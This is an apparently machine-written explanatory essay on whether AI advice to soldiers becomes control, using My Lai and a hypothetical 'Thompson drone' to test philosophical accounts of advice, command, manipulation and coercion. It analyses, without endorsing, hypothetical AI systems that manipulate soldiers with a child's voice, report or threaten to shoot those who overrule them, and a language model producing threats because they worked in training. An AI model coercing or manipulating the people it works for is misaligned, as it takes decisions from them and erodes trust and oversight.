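# Human agency under AI advice in military decisions: from advice that can be ignored to coercion

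## How could a machine's advice to soldiers become control?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, sort intelligence and compare courses of action. American forces have relied on one, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. They struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Ukraine has its own systems, such as Delta, and Israel used two named Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

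In all these cases, the human formally makes the decision. Human agency here means a person's capacity to decide and act for their own reasons, including the capacity to disregard or contradict a machine. How much agency a person keeps depends partly on what happens to them if they refuse the machine's advice. Two American scholars have examined this problem using an imaginary drone modeled on a real helicopter pilot.

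### My Lai, 16 March 1968

On the morning of 16 March 1968, helicopters landed C Company, an American infantry unit, beside a South Vietnamese hamlet that the Army called My Lai (4). *The Choices Made* (Bock, 2002) records that the company had taken 28 casualties in its three months in the country, five of them deaths, and that mines, booby traps and snipers had caused them all. The men had hardly seen an enemy they could shoot at.

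Lieutenant General William Peers later led the Army's inquiry, and Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* reproduces much of the inquiry's report. Commanders expected to find a Viet Cong battalion. They told the company's officers that most of the population sympathized with the enemy and that the civilians would have left for market by seven. Nobody gave instructions for protecting any who had stayed. The company's captain, Ernest Medina, also spoke of revenge when he briefed his men.

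The soldiers met no resistance, and C Company's only casualty was a man who shot himself in the foot with a jammed pistol. They killed old men, women and children in their houses, on the trails, and in a ditch where they had herded seventy or more people. Peers estimated a minimum of 175 to 200 dead from American testimony alone. Army criminal investigators used a census to estimate 347 dead for the hamlet, and Bock gives a later tally of 504.

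Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, 24, was flying a small scout helicopter over the area with a crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and a door gunner, Lawrence Colburn. When they saw wounded villagers, Thompson marked them with smoke so that medics could find them. He had no radio link to the troops below and could talk only to the lower of his two escorting gunships. Its crew relayed his messages to the crew of the higher one, who relayed them to the task force.

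Thompson landed at the ditch and asked a sergeant to help the people still alive in it. The sergeant offered to help them out of their misery. In *Hugh Thompson*, a talk about that day, Thompson remembered taking this for a joke. As the helicopter pulled away, his crew saw a soldier firing into the ditch. Then one of Thompson's requests for medical help seems to have been relayed by radio as a report of eight or nine enemy dead with military gear. The task force commander sent Medina to collect the gear, and on that errand Medina shot a woman. Colburn told HistoryNet that the crew had marked her for help and watched Medina shoot her.

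Soon afterwards Andreotta spotted children in a bunker, with a squad of Americans walking toward it. Thompson landed between them and asked the lieutenant in charge to help get the children out. The lieutenant said the way to get them out was with a hand grenade. Thompson told him to hold his men where they were, and told his own crew to shoot if the Americans fired on him or the villagers. Then he walked to the bunker, coaxed the people out, and persuaded a friend to land a gunship and fly them to safety. Witnesses' counts of the people rescued range from nine to sixteen.

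Accounts differ on what Thompson said to the lieutenant. Thompson recalled making a request and saying "please." Colburn told Bock that Thompson later told him he had also said, "My guns are on you." Colburn also insisted to HistoryNet that nobody pointed a weapon at anybody. He kept his own gun aimed at the ground, and forty years later he still didn't know whether he would have fired. The Army's citation for the medal it eventually gave Thompson, which Military Times reproduces, states that he "was prepared to open fire" on American troops. The evidence doesn't settle whether the lieutenant heard an explicit threat to shoot or only a request from an angry man of lower rank with a running helicopter and two armed crewmen behind him. It also isn't quite certain who the lieutenant was. Thompson picked William Calley out of a lineup in 1969, while Peers thought it was probably Stephen Brooks,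 and Colburn agreed with Peers.

Thompson flew back to base and reported the killing. Apparently in response, the task force commander sent Medina an order against unnecessary killing, but most of the killing was already over. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, interviewed Thompson. Peers concluded that Henderson then set out to conceal the crime.

### A drone in Thompson's place

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine soldiers in the same state of mind on a future battlefield, with what they call a "Thompson drone" overhead instead of Thompson. Emelia Probasco is a former naval officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, and Minji Jang is a philosopher there. In their scenario, the drone's software identifies the people under attack as unarmed civilians and contacts the troops by text message or synthetic voice to stop them.

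Such a drone would have the direct line to soldiers on the ground that Thompson lacked. Colburn thought a line like that might have stopped things earlier, and he may have been right about some of the soldiers. But the sergeant at the ditch could clearly see whom he was dealing with. An order from Medina at around 9:20 did stop one platoon, which had already killed at least sixty people. According to the inquiry text at Digital History, the platoon complied promptly and let the surviving villagers of the next hamlet go. Those men responded to authority. A drone that could only give them facts would have lacked that authority, which is why a more forceful one is tempting.

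Probasco and Jang wrote in May 2025 that the drone was not yet possible but increasingly plausible. In August 2026, Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, gave reasons to think it is still some way off. Telling a combatant from a noncombatant requires an understanding of context. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning might provide it, but they have hardly been used outside simulations and demonstrations. The best object detectors perform roughly 30 percent worse on hardware that a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Low demand may also be a problem. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says in an interview in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them."

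Probasco and Jang set aside the engineering and ask what a working Thompson drone would be to the soldiers underneath it.

### Tool, coach, enforcer

They sort machines by asking how much discretion the machine has over goals, and whether the human can disregard it.

Probasco and Jang use discretion to distinguish a tool from a coach. In their example, an alarm clock works against its owner's wish to go on sleeping, but it is a tool because it does one narrow thing that the owner set it to do. If the clock recommended finding a job with a later start, it would be weighing one of the owner's aims against another, and they would call it a coach. They classify target-recognition software and missile defense as tools. Their examples of coaches are fitness apps and a US intelligence research project called REASON, which prompts analysts to look for further evidence or consider other explanations.

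The Thompson drone counts as a coach under that distinction. Probasco and Jang distinguish an army's global goals, the aims of a whole operation, from its local goals, the smaller tasks that serve them. A message telling a lieutenant to stop shooting involves both, because it puts protecting noncombatants ahead of destroying the enemy and calls for an immediate step, such as holding fire while somebody takes another look.

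Probasco and Jang distinguish a coach from an enforcer based on human agency, meaning a person's ability to ignore or contradict the machine. The machine is a coach if the person has enough agency to disregard it, and an enforcer otherwise.

The two questions allow four combinations of answers, and the three names cover only three. A barrier that drops across a road whenever a sensor trips fits the fourth. It is a tool in the sense that it has no discretion over anybody's goals, but the driver can't override it. Probasco and Jang don't discuss machines like this. The barrier suggests, though, that a machine needs no intelligence to take away someone's choice, and that the worry about control is separable from the worry about clever software.

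A machine can also influence how a soldier reasons, even if he is free to disregard its advice. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins* distinguishes control over one's actions from control over one's reasoning. Software that determines which options appear on a screen, and how many, can steer a person who remains free to pick any of them. A lieutenant who knows a village only through a drone's images may ignore all its advice and still base his reasoning on the images it selected.

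### From a message to a threat

Probasco and Jang then make the drone progressively harder to refuse. In the mildest case, the soldiers can ignore it without penalty, as people can ignore a personal trainer who tells them to exercise. It may still be a nuisance, since it can send overhead pictures of the civilians, repeat its alerts, and even assess the soldiers' mental state and adjust its tone to suit. The soldiers can also override it by acting against its recommendation or cancelling something it is doing. Probasco and Jang judge that people in this position keep a high degree of agency.

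Soldiers may still use the advice badly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm and acting on wrong guidance. With a Thompson drone, a squad might take the lack of an alarm as proof that a house held no civilians, or hold its fire against real attackers because the drone had labeled them harmless. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment.

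Next, suppose that the drone records the commander's decision to disregard it and reports the violation to a higher headquarters. Probasco and Jang hold that the commander still has agency here, though less than before. The drone is now like a sports coach who can pull a player off the field or throw them off the team. Its message may be worded the same as before, and the commander can physically do all the same things, but the commander now stands to lose something by ignoring the machine, apart from the consequences of being wrong.

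How much an officer risks by overruling the drone depends on how his superiors would respond. Thompson's own report of the killing went up to a colonel who buried it. A lieutenant who expected his superiors to do the same would have little to fear from a drone's log, but he would have a great deal to fear if he expected a court-martial. The log would presumably record good refusals along with bad ones. If the drone has mistaken armed men for farmers, an officer who rightly overrules it has to hope that whoever reads the log works out that he was correct.

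Finally, Probasco and Jang consider a drone that threatens to shoot. They quote Thompson's instruction to his crew at the bunker and ask what would follow if the drone "had threatened the same." They answer that soldiers could not ignore or override a drone that was ready to fire, so it would be an enforcer.

The parallel with My Lai is looser than they make it. Thompson's words, as they quote them, were meant for Colburn and Andreotta, who had to lean in close to hear him over the engine. The lieutenant may never have known of the order. That matters for the drone, because its readiness to shoot can influence a soldier's decision before the first shot only if someone has announced it. Soldiers facing a machine with a firing rule could also hardly count on the kind of hesitation Colburn described. He told HistoryNet that he would not have known whom to shoot, since he didn't know who had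 done what.

Soldiers can defy an armed drone at the risk of their lives, and they can shoot at it. Probasco and Jang themselves wonder what would happen if a commander fired on the drone "to be rid of its pestering." An enforcer that soldiers "could not ignore" is therefore a machine that nobody could reasonably be expected to defy, even if defiance is possible.

### A spectrum, and some open questions

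Probasco and Jang accept that there is no clear line between having agency and lacking it. They describe a spectrum from an AI that responds only when prompted, and that people can ignore or switch off at will, to the AI that threatens to shoot. They think even a message that is easy to ignore will have some influence, and designers and commanders choose how much when they decide between a line of text, a loud voice on the radio and an emotionally manipulative appeal.

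A more active machine doesn't always reduce soldiers' agency. A coach that helps a unit sort out its priorities might support it, provided that the soldiers can still overrule the coach. But a coach may also fail to prevent a massacre like My Lai, and Probasco and Jang see a possible trade-off between having a drone that reliably stops massacres and letting soldiers exercise their own judgment. They don't advocate giving machines more authority for the sake of effectiveness. They also ask whether a soldier who consents to deploy with an AI overseer has already exercised the agency in question by consenting, but they don't answer.

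Three more of their questions concern how advice is presented. Will people hesitate more to ignore a recommendation in a humanlike synthetic voice than the same recommendation on a screen? Will they defer more to a system labeled "expert advisor" than to an identical one labeled "support tool"? Would a persuasive chatbot reduce human agency? None of these changes need increase the penalty for ignoring the advice. If they do reduce agency, they must do so by some means other than the reports and threats that make the Thompson drone an enforcer.

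## What separates advice from manipulation, command and coercion?

Suppose that a lieutenant and his squad are firing on a house. Overhead is Probasco and Jang's Thompson drone, whose software has identified the people inside as unarmed villagers. The drone could send any of six messages:

- an image of the civilians
- "I advise you to cease fire"
- an appeal to stop, in the voice of a child
- "Cease fire, by order of brigade"
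- "Your refusal will be reported"
- "Cease fire or I shoot"

The lieutenant might stop after any of them. Whether he decided for himself would depend on why he stopped, and philosophers have drawn several distinctions that help to answer that.

### Counsel and command

Hobbes noted in *Leviathan* (1651) that command and advice are hard to tell apart by grammar, since a commander and an adviser both say "do this." A commander expects the hearer to act simply because the commander wills it, while an adviser argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes inferred that nobody can be obliged to follow advice, because a person who ignores it hurts only himself.

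That reasoning suits a doctor's advice better than the drone's. If the lieutenant ignores "I advise you to cease fire," the villagers suffer. He has a duty to stop, but he had it before the drone sent the message. The message is still advice in the ordinary sense, because it recommends something and leaves the choice to him.

Advice may turn into command. Hobbes held that this happens if the hearer has covenanted to follow it, which bears on Probasco and Jang's question about soldiers who consent to deploy with an AI overseer. On Hobbes's view, a squad that had promised to follow the drone's advice would be under command, whatever the system was called. He also observed that army leaders sweeten their orders by putting them "in the tune and phrase of counsel." A lieutenant who knows that his colonel expects compliance may be right to hear "I advise you" as an order.

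The image contains no instruction. Hobbes thought a counsellor's job was to show the consequences of an action as plainly as the evidence allowed, and the image comes close to doing that. But a person or a piece of software has to choose the image and caption it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate, though the risk is the same. A caption can likewise present the same fact as "nine of the ten people inside are unarmed" or "one of the ten people inside is armed".

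The entry rejects the argument, made by some defenders of such framing, that it can't be manipulative because every caption has to take some form. Passengers in a crowded subway car, it points out, can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. An honest image is information, the mildest kind of advice. If someone had cropped a rifleman out of it, it would be manipulative on most accounts of manipulation.

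### Orders from brigade

A command such as "Cease fire, by order of brigade" gives the lieutenant a different kind of reason. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a commander with a bank robber. A gunman who says "Hand over the money or I will shoot" orders the clerk to do it, but it would be odd to say that he "gave an order," because that phrase suggests a right to give orders. A command comes from someone with a settled place in a hierarchy, such as a general, and need not involve a threat. Hart described it as primarily "an appeal not to fear but to respect for authority."

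In a later essay Hart wrote that authority creates reasons that are "content independent and peremptory." A reason is content-independent if it holds whatever the speaker has ordered. It is peremptory, as *A Few Words on Authority* explains, if it cuts off the hearer's own deliberation and replaces his other reasons. The image gives the lieutenant a reason to stop only if there really are civilians in the house, while the order gives him a reason to stop regardless of who is inside. An order from brigade to move to another hill would have given him the same kind of reason.

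Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, says that people obey a command when they act because of who issued it, and not because of any other merit in complying. A lieutenant who receives the order to hold fire, looks at the image and stops because he sees children has done what brigade wanted without obeying it. The platoon that stopped killing at My Lai on Captain Medina's order seems to have obeyed in this sense, since its men had already seen whom they were killing. Such obedience can also be dangerous. Soldiers who hold fire because brigade says so may open fire for the same reason, and a machine that can issue orders on brigade's behalf could start an attack as easily as end one.

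The philosopher Joseph Raz asked when it makes sense to defer like this. On his analysis a command gives its hearer two reasons at once. One is a reason to do as he is told, and the other is an "exclusionary" reason not to act on considerations that point the other way. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that Raz placed on legitimate authority:

- **Normal justification:** people conform better to the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't.
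- **Independence:** the matter is one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it commands.

Almost any drone that could tell infants from soldiers would have improved on C Company's judgment. A disciplined squad taking fire from the house might do worse by deferring to the drone if the drone had misidentified the gunmen. So the same drone could meet Raz's normal justification condition for one unit and fail it for another. His independence condition is easier to meet, because he meant it to protect the choices through which people shape their own lives, and killing villagers isn't plausibly one of those.

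What happened at brigade determines whether the message meets the dependence condition. If an officer there looked at the house and decided, the drone is only relaying a human command. If brigade instead issued a standing order to hold fire whenever the drone finds only civilians, officers weighed the reasons in general, though not for this house. The message is a lie if nobody at brigade decided anything and the software attached brigade's name because soldiers respond to it.

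In later work Raz added the condition that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby points out that people don't need this knowledge to do the right thing, since fear of punishment could make them do it just as reliably. Raz needs the condition to support his claim that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgment, as they do when they follow advice or use a technical device. (Kirby argues that Raz's defense of governments that promote the good life works only without the condition, so Raz has to give up one or the other.) A lieutenant who has watched the drone perform in training meets the condition because he can judge for himself that it deserves deference, but one who first encounters it in the middle of a battle can't make that judgment.

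Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, takes a stricter view of who can command, arguing that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative instructions. On this view, the drone could pass on brigade's order but could never give its own. Unlike Hart, Himma also argues that an instruction has authority only if a sanction backs it. Armies punish disobedience, and the words "by order of brigade" will remind a lieutenant of that. Both philosophers could call the message a command if brigade really issued it, but for Himma the penalty is part of what makes it one.

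### The child's voice

When a child's voice begs the squad to stop, the soldiers face no penalty for refusing and hear hardly any argument. Hobbes would have called the plea exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed," and he thought counsellors should not use language meant to stir up passion. He associated exhortation with crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the speaker's reasons. A lieutenant could do that with a drone that answered questions over a private channel, but soldiers listening to a loudspeaker couldn't.

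The modern question is whether the voice is manipulative. Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions." That would explain how a voice could reduce a soldier's agency even though refusing has no worse consequences for him than before. But philosophers disagree about what the perversion consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most of their answers into three families.

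Some say manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nagging is a counterexample, because people commonly call it manipulative even when it is done openly. A drone that repeated its alert every five seconds until the squad gave in would be hiding nothing. A definition that covered every influence that isn't rational would be too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can move people who learn nothing new from them, and they aren't obviously manipulative. On the hidden-influence view, the child's voice manipulates the soldiers only if they don't realize how it is influencing them.

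Others treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make other people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states, for instance by inducing guilt that the situation doesn't warrant. If the soldiers think a real child is calling from the house, they have been tricked. If there are children in the house and the soldiers know the voice comes from the drone, their pity is appropriate and nobody has tricked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative.

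Suppose that the drone is wrong and the house contains only gunmen. The soldiers' pity is misplaced, though the designers of the appeal thought it would fit. Philosophers who judge the appeal by the facts would call it manipulation, and those who judge it by what the influencer believes would not. The trickery account has its own counterexamples in charm, peer pressure and nagging, which need not involve a false belief or a misplaced emotion.

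Those cases are easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. The child's pleading would count as manipulation if it made refusal painful enough, even if every soldier knew a machine was producing it. The view doesn't cover misdirection without pressure, such as the cropped photograph.

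Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the account of manipulation as trickery also fails. He defines manipulators as people who influence others without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what they want. This definition suits machines better because nobody has to intend a deception. Engineers who tested forty voices and kept the one that soldiers disobeyed least would be manipulating soldiers in this sense, whether or not what the voice said was true. Massimo Renzo's definition also covers people who do the right thing, if someone has deliberately led them to do it for the wrong reason.

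The child's voice is therefore manipulation if the soldiers take it for a real child, and probably also if its designers chose it only because it works. The case for calling it manipulation is weaker if the soldiers know what they are hearing and the danger to children is real. Whether an army may use it is a separate question, because few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

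### Nozick's conditions for coercion

"Cease fire or I shoot" changes the lieutenant's options. Most later work on such threats starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion." The university handout *Coercion* (2026) reconstructs seven conditions from it, all of which have to hold. In the lieutenant's case they are:

1. Someone threatens to bring about a consequence, or to have others do so, if the lieutenant keeps firing, and knows that this is a threat.
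2. The threatened consequence makes it substantially less attractive to keep firing.
3. Part of the threatener's reason for deciding on that consequence is to make firing less attractive.
4. The lieutenant stops firing.
5. Part of his reason for stopping is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. He knows that someone has threatened him.
7. The consequence would leave him worse off, and would not merely defeat the purpose of firing.

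Several of these conditions for coercion come from odd cases. Someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means to shoot, but the hearer notices a loose rock above him and takes the shout for a friendly warning. He stops out of caution and hasn't been coerced, so coercion must require that the hearer know about the threat. Another man understands the threat but stops only because he would hate to upset the speaker. He hasn't been coerced either, so the threatened consequence must be part of the hearer's reason for stopping.

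The last condition comes from an example in which a man says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." He makes talking pointless without harming the talker. A drone could do something similar by announcing that it would sound a siren before the squad's next shot, so that the villagers in the house could run. A lieutenant bent on killing them would have less reason to fire, but on Nozick's account the drone would not have coerced him.

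By these conditions, Hugh Thompson coerced the lieutenant at the bunker only if the lieutenant understood the threat and held his men back partly because he feared being shot.

On Nozick's account, a drone has not coerced the lieutenant if he defies it, because coercion requires that he stop. Kiener reports in the encyclopedia article *Coercion* that most theorists agree, but that others regard coercion as a technique that someone can use without success. The second usage better fits Probasco and Jang's "enforcer", which is their name for a kind of machine, because an army has to know what kind of machine it is fielding before anyone has obeyed or defied it.

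Nozick also left physical force out of his account of coercion. If the drone disabled the squad's rifles, it would limit what the soldiers could do rather than influence what they chose. Kiener calls this physical coercion, and some legal and political theorists treat imprisonment as the standard example of coercion.

### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off for agreeing. Telling them apart requires a baseline against which to measure "worse" and "better." Nozick used the normal or expected course of events, and then described a case in which "expected" has two meanings. An owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people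 ought to treat each other.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten. Alan Wertheimer, whose book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard on coercion, always used a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, usually because it would violate his rights. It coerces him if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. David Zimmerman measured threats against what would ordinarily happen, whether or not it was right.

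These baselines give different results for the armed drone. Soldiers don't ordinarily expect their own army's aircraft to shoot them, so "Cease fire or I shoot" is a threat on an expected-course baseline, no matter who is in the house. On Wertheimer's baseline, the answer depends on what the lieutenant is entitled to do, even when the words, the weapon and his fear are the same. If gunmen are firing at his squad from the house, he has a right to shoot back, and the drone is threatening to violate that right. If the lieutenant is massacring villagers, he arguably has no right to carry on unharmed, in which case the message doesn't coerce him.

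Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot." Critics of moral baselines think the officer is obviously coercing the suspect, and doing so legitimately. Their view seems right when the question is whether a soldier is still deciding for himself, since a justified threat leaves him no more choice than an unjustified one. The moral baseline is more useful for judging whether anybody has wronged him, or whether the threat excuses what he did, which is the legal question of duress.

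Other philosophers judge coercion by the pressure on the person, without using a baseline. Harry Frankfurt held that a threat coerces only if the victim's desire to avoid the penalty is so powerful that it would move him whether or not he thought complying was reasonable. Because soldiers train to act under fire, some might never feel a desire that strong. Joel Feinberg measured the pressure by how bad the threatened outcome seems to the person who faces it. Awkwardly, this means someone who dreads being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat. A career threat might likewise put more pressure on an ambitious officer than on a braver or less ambitious one.

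### "Your refusal will be reported"

This message is the hardest of the six to classify. A speaker gives a warning when it describes a bad consequence that it won't bring about itself, and makes a threat when it says that it, or someone it acts for, will make the hearer worse off for refusing. The message looks like a threat because the drone files the report and headquarters carries out the punishment. But under Nozick's third condition, whether it is a threat depends on why there is a report at all.

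The handout *Coercion* describes Nozick's examples of employers who announce before a union vote that they will close the business if the union wins. One employer would rather stay open but commits to closing to frighten the voters, which is a threat. Another would close anyway and says so only to inform people, which is a warning. In the disputed case, the employer would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick considered a similar case, in which a teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, and his intuition was that the teacher is giving a warning. The teacher speaks up to change the student's behavior but would have failed him anyway.

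Suppose the drone automatically logs everything it sees so that investigators can reconstruct accidents. The log would include the lieutenant's refusal regardless of what anyone wanted him to do, so a message telling him this is a warning. If the army built the log to make officers obey the drone, the message is a threat, even though the logging is automatic. Speed cameras are automatic too, and towns install them to make drivers slow down.

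An army might also keep the log for investigators but have the drone mention it because officers then behave better. This is the teacher's case, where, according to the handout, critics may find Nozick's distinction unstable. It looks especially unstable for armies, which seldom build anything for a single reason. For a threat, Nozick requires only that deterrence be part of the reason for the consequence. At least one of the people who approved a log of refusals very likely hoped it would reduce them, so most messages of this kind are probably threats.

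The lieutenant can't know what the people who approved the log were thinking, and he faces the same court-martial either way. If pressure is what matters, as Feinberg thought, the warning and the threat burden him equally. Nozick's conditions also imply, strangely, that if the lieutenant wrongly believes the log is routine, the army hasn't coerced him even though it meant to, because he doesn't know that anyone has threatened him.

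A threat to report the lieutenant is coercion only if it leaves him no reasonable alternative. The prospect of years in prison might do that, but a note in his file probably wouldn't. Wertheimer's baseline is another reason to doubt that the message is coercive, because reporting a real crime doesn't make the criminal worse off than he ought to be.

Kiener describes an exception that some theorists make for blackmail, in which someone ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand, such as threatening to report a person's crimes unless he enrolls in a clinical trial. The exception does not apply to the drone, because it demands that the lieutenant stop the conduct it would report. It would apply to an operator who offered to delete the footage in return for a favor.

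The army could also let soldiers see the camera without sending any message. Nozick treated this as deterrence without a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scott Anderson's "enforcement approach," which starts instead from the power some people have to enforce decisions about what others do, by force or the threat of it. On this approach, a standing arrangement such as the criminal law can be coercive even if nobody can point to a particular act it prevented. A log backed by military police would seem to be coercive too.

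### Who coerces when the machine utters the threat?

Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or a group of people can coerce, which would rule out the armed drone even though its message contains the word "I." Nozick's conditions suggest why, since they require the threatener to choose the consequence partly to change the lieutenant's mind. It is doubtful that software following a firing rule has chosen anything for a reason, but the people who wrote and approved the rule have.

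In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Such an account explains the lieutenant's predicament well but explains little about who put him in it. Anderson instead focuses on whoever created the difference in power, for example by taking up arms, or used one that already existed, as a police officer does with a citizen. In the drone's case, that is the army, which armed the machine and already commanded the soldiers underneath it.

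Automation can make the army's role harder to see. An officer might say over the radio, "Stop, or the drone will shoot you, and I can't prevent it." If he had no hand in the firing rule, he is warning the lieutenant rather than threatening him. The army as a whole can't make that excuse. By automating the decision to fire, it commits itself in advance, like the employer who would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to frighten the voters. Nozick counted such commitments as threats.

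It is harder to say who coerces if nobody planned the threat. Suppose a language model on an unarmed drone generates "Cease fire or I shoot" because threatening language worked in training. Nozick thought that a successful bluff coerces its victim, so the threat could be coercive even though the drone has no gun. But no person made the threat. If only people can coerce, nobody has coerced a lieutenant who stops firing because he fears for his life. A commander who learned that the drone did this, and kept flying it because it worked, would be making the threat himself. Until then, the army may be guilty of careless design, but it hasn't threatened anyone.

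## Is there a sharp line between having agency and lacking it?

Probasco and Jang hold that no clear line separates agency from its absence, and few people would dispute this. But an ancient puzzle can be used to argue from the lack of a clear line to a much stranger conclusion, that no penalty ever takes away anyone's freedom to refuse.

### One more hour in detention

Suppose the army gives an officer one hour in detention for ignoring the drone. He is plainly free to ignore it. He would still be free if the penalty were two hours, since one extra hour can't turn a free choice into an unfree one. Repeating this step about 263,000 times raises the penalty to thirty years, and by the same reasoning he is still free to ignore the drone. The argument also works in reverse. If thirty years leaves him no real choice, then so does thirty years less an hour, and so on down to a single hour.

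Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek for "heap," because the original asked how many grains of wheat make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, and gives three conditions for constructing one. The cases must form a series on a scale that decides whether the term applies, neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the term must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. "Free to refuse" seems to meet these conditions, though one could doubt both that a single scale decides whether it applies and that a penalty can ever make it false.

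The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make. A staff officer who raises the penalty for ignoring the drone every year could reason the same way. Each increase would be too small to object to, but after enough of them hardly any lieutenant would dare to refuse.

### Where the argument fails

If an argument proves both that everyone is free and that nobody is, it contains a mistake. Most philosophers who study vagueness think they can identify the mistake, but they disagree about what it is.

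Timothy Williamson and other "epistemicists" believe that there is a sharp line and that we can't know where it is. On their view, one of the steps is false, because some particular hour, maybe the 4,117th, makes the officer unfree. Which hour it is depends on how all speakers of the language are disposed to use the word, and nobody can survey that. This view keeps ordinary logic, since it is always either true or false that an officer is free. But even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe, and a hidden line would be no use to an army. Anyone who set the penalty an hour short of the line and judged the officer free would be right only by luck. Williamson holds that knowledge of vague matters needs a margin for error, so we can know that an officer is free only if he would also be free under a slightly heavier penalty.

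Supervaluationists, such as Rosanna Keefe, think that our words leave a range of borderline cases undecided. "Free to refuse" can be made precise in many acceptable ways. One might put the limit at a month in detention and another at two years. On this view, a statement is true if it is true on all of them. So it is true that an officer facing one hour in detention is free to refuse and that an officer facing thirty years isn't, but "an officer facing six months is free to refuse" is neither true nor false. The argument fails because every way of making the phrase precise puts a cutoff somewhere. Oddly, this means it is true that some hour makes the difference, but not true of any particular hour that it does.

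Others hold that truth comes in degrees. It might be completely true that the officer is free at one hour, a little less true at a month, and completely false by thirty years. Each step in the argument is then very nearly true, but the tiny shortfalls add up over a quarter of a million steps. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, leans toward this approach because the alternatives need borders that nobody can defend. Epistemicists need one between free and unfree, and supervaluationists need one between the clear cases and the borderline ones, which seems just as blurry. But it is hard to imagine what would justify saying that it is 0.62 true, and not 0.61 true, that an officer is free.

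Probasco and Jang's claim that agency lies on a spectrum is compatible with all of these views. Height comes in degrees and can be measured, but "tall" is still vague. Similarly, an officer can have more or less freedom to refuse, whichever account of the word "free" is correct. The three accounts also classify the ends of the scale the same way, so a blurred boundary is no reason to treat thirty years like one hour. That conclusion would follow only if vague words were empty or incoherent, in which case we would also have to give up "heap", "bald" and "old".

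### What a penalty does to a decision

A small model illustrates what the steps do. Its numbers don't come from any experiment.

The drone advises an officer to hold fire. Let *p* be the chance that the drone is right, as the officer judges it. If he obeys and the drone is wrong, he loses *W*, perhaps because gunmen in the house shoot his men. If he ignores it and the drone is right, he loses *M*, because he has killed villagers. Any refusal also costs him a penalty, *s*. Obeying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and ignoring has an expected cost of *pM* + *s*. Ignoring the drone therefore pays only if

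*p* < (*W* − *s*)/(*W* + *M*).

Suppose instead that the army punishes only refusals that turn out to be mistaken. Ignoring then costs *p*(*M* + *s*), and it pays if

*p* < *W*/(*W* + *M* + *s*).

With *W* and *M* both set at 100, the thresholds are:

| Penalty (*s*) | Army punishes every refusal | Army punishes only mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
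| 100 | 0 | 0.33 |

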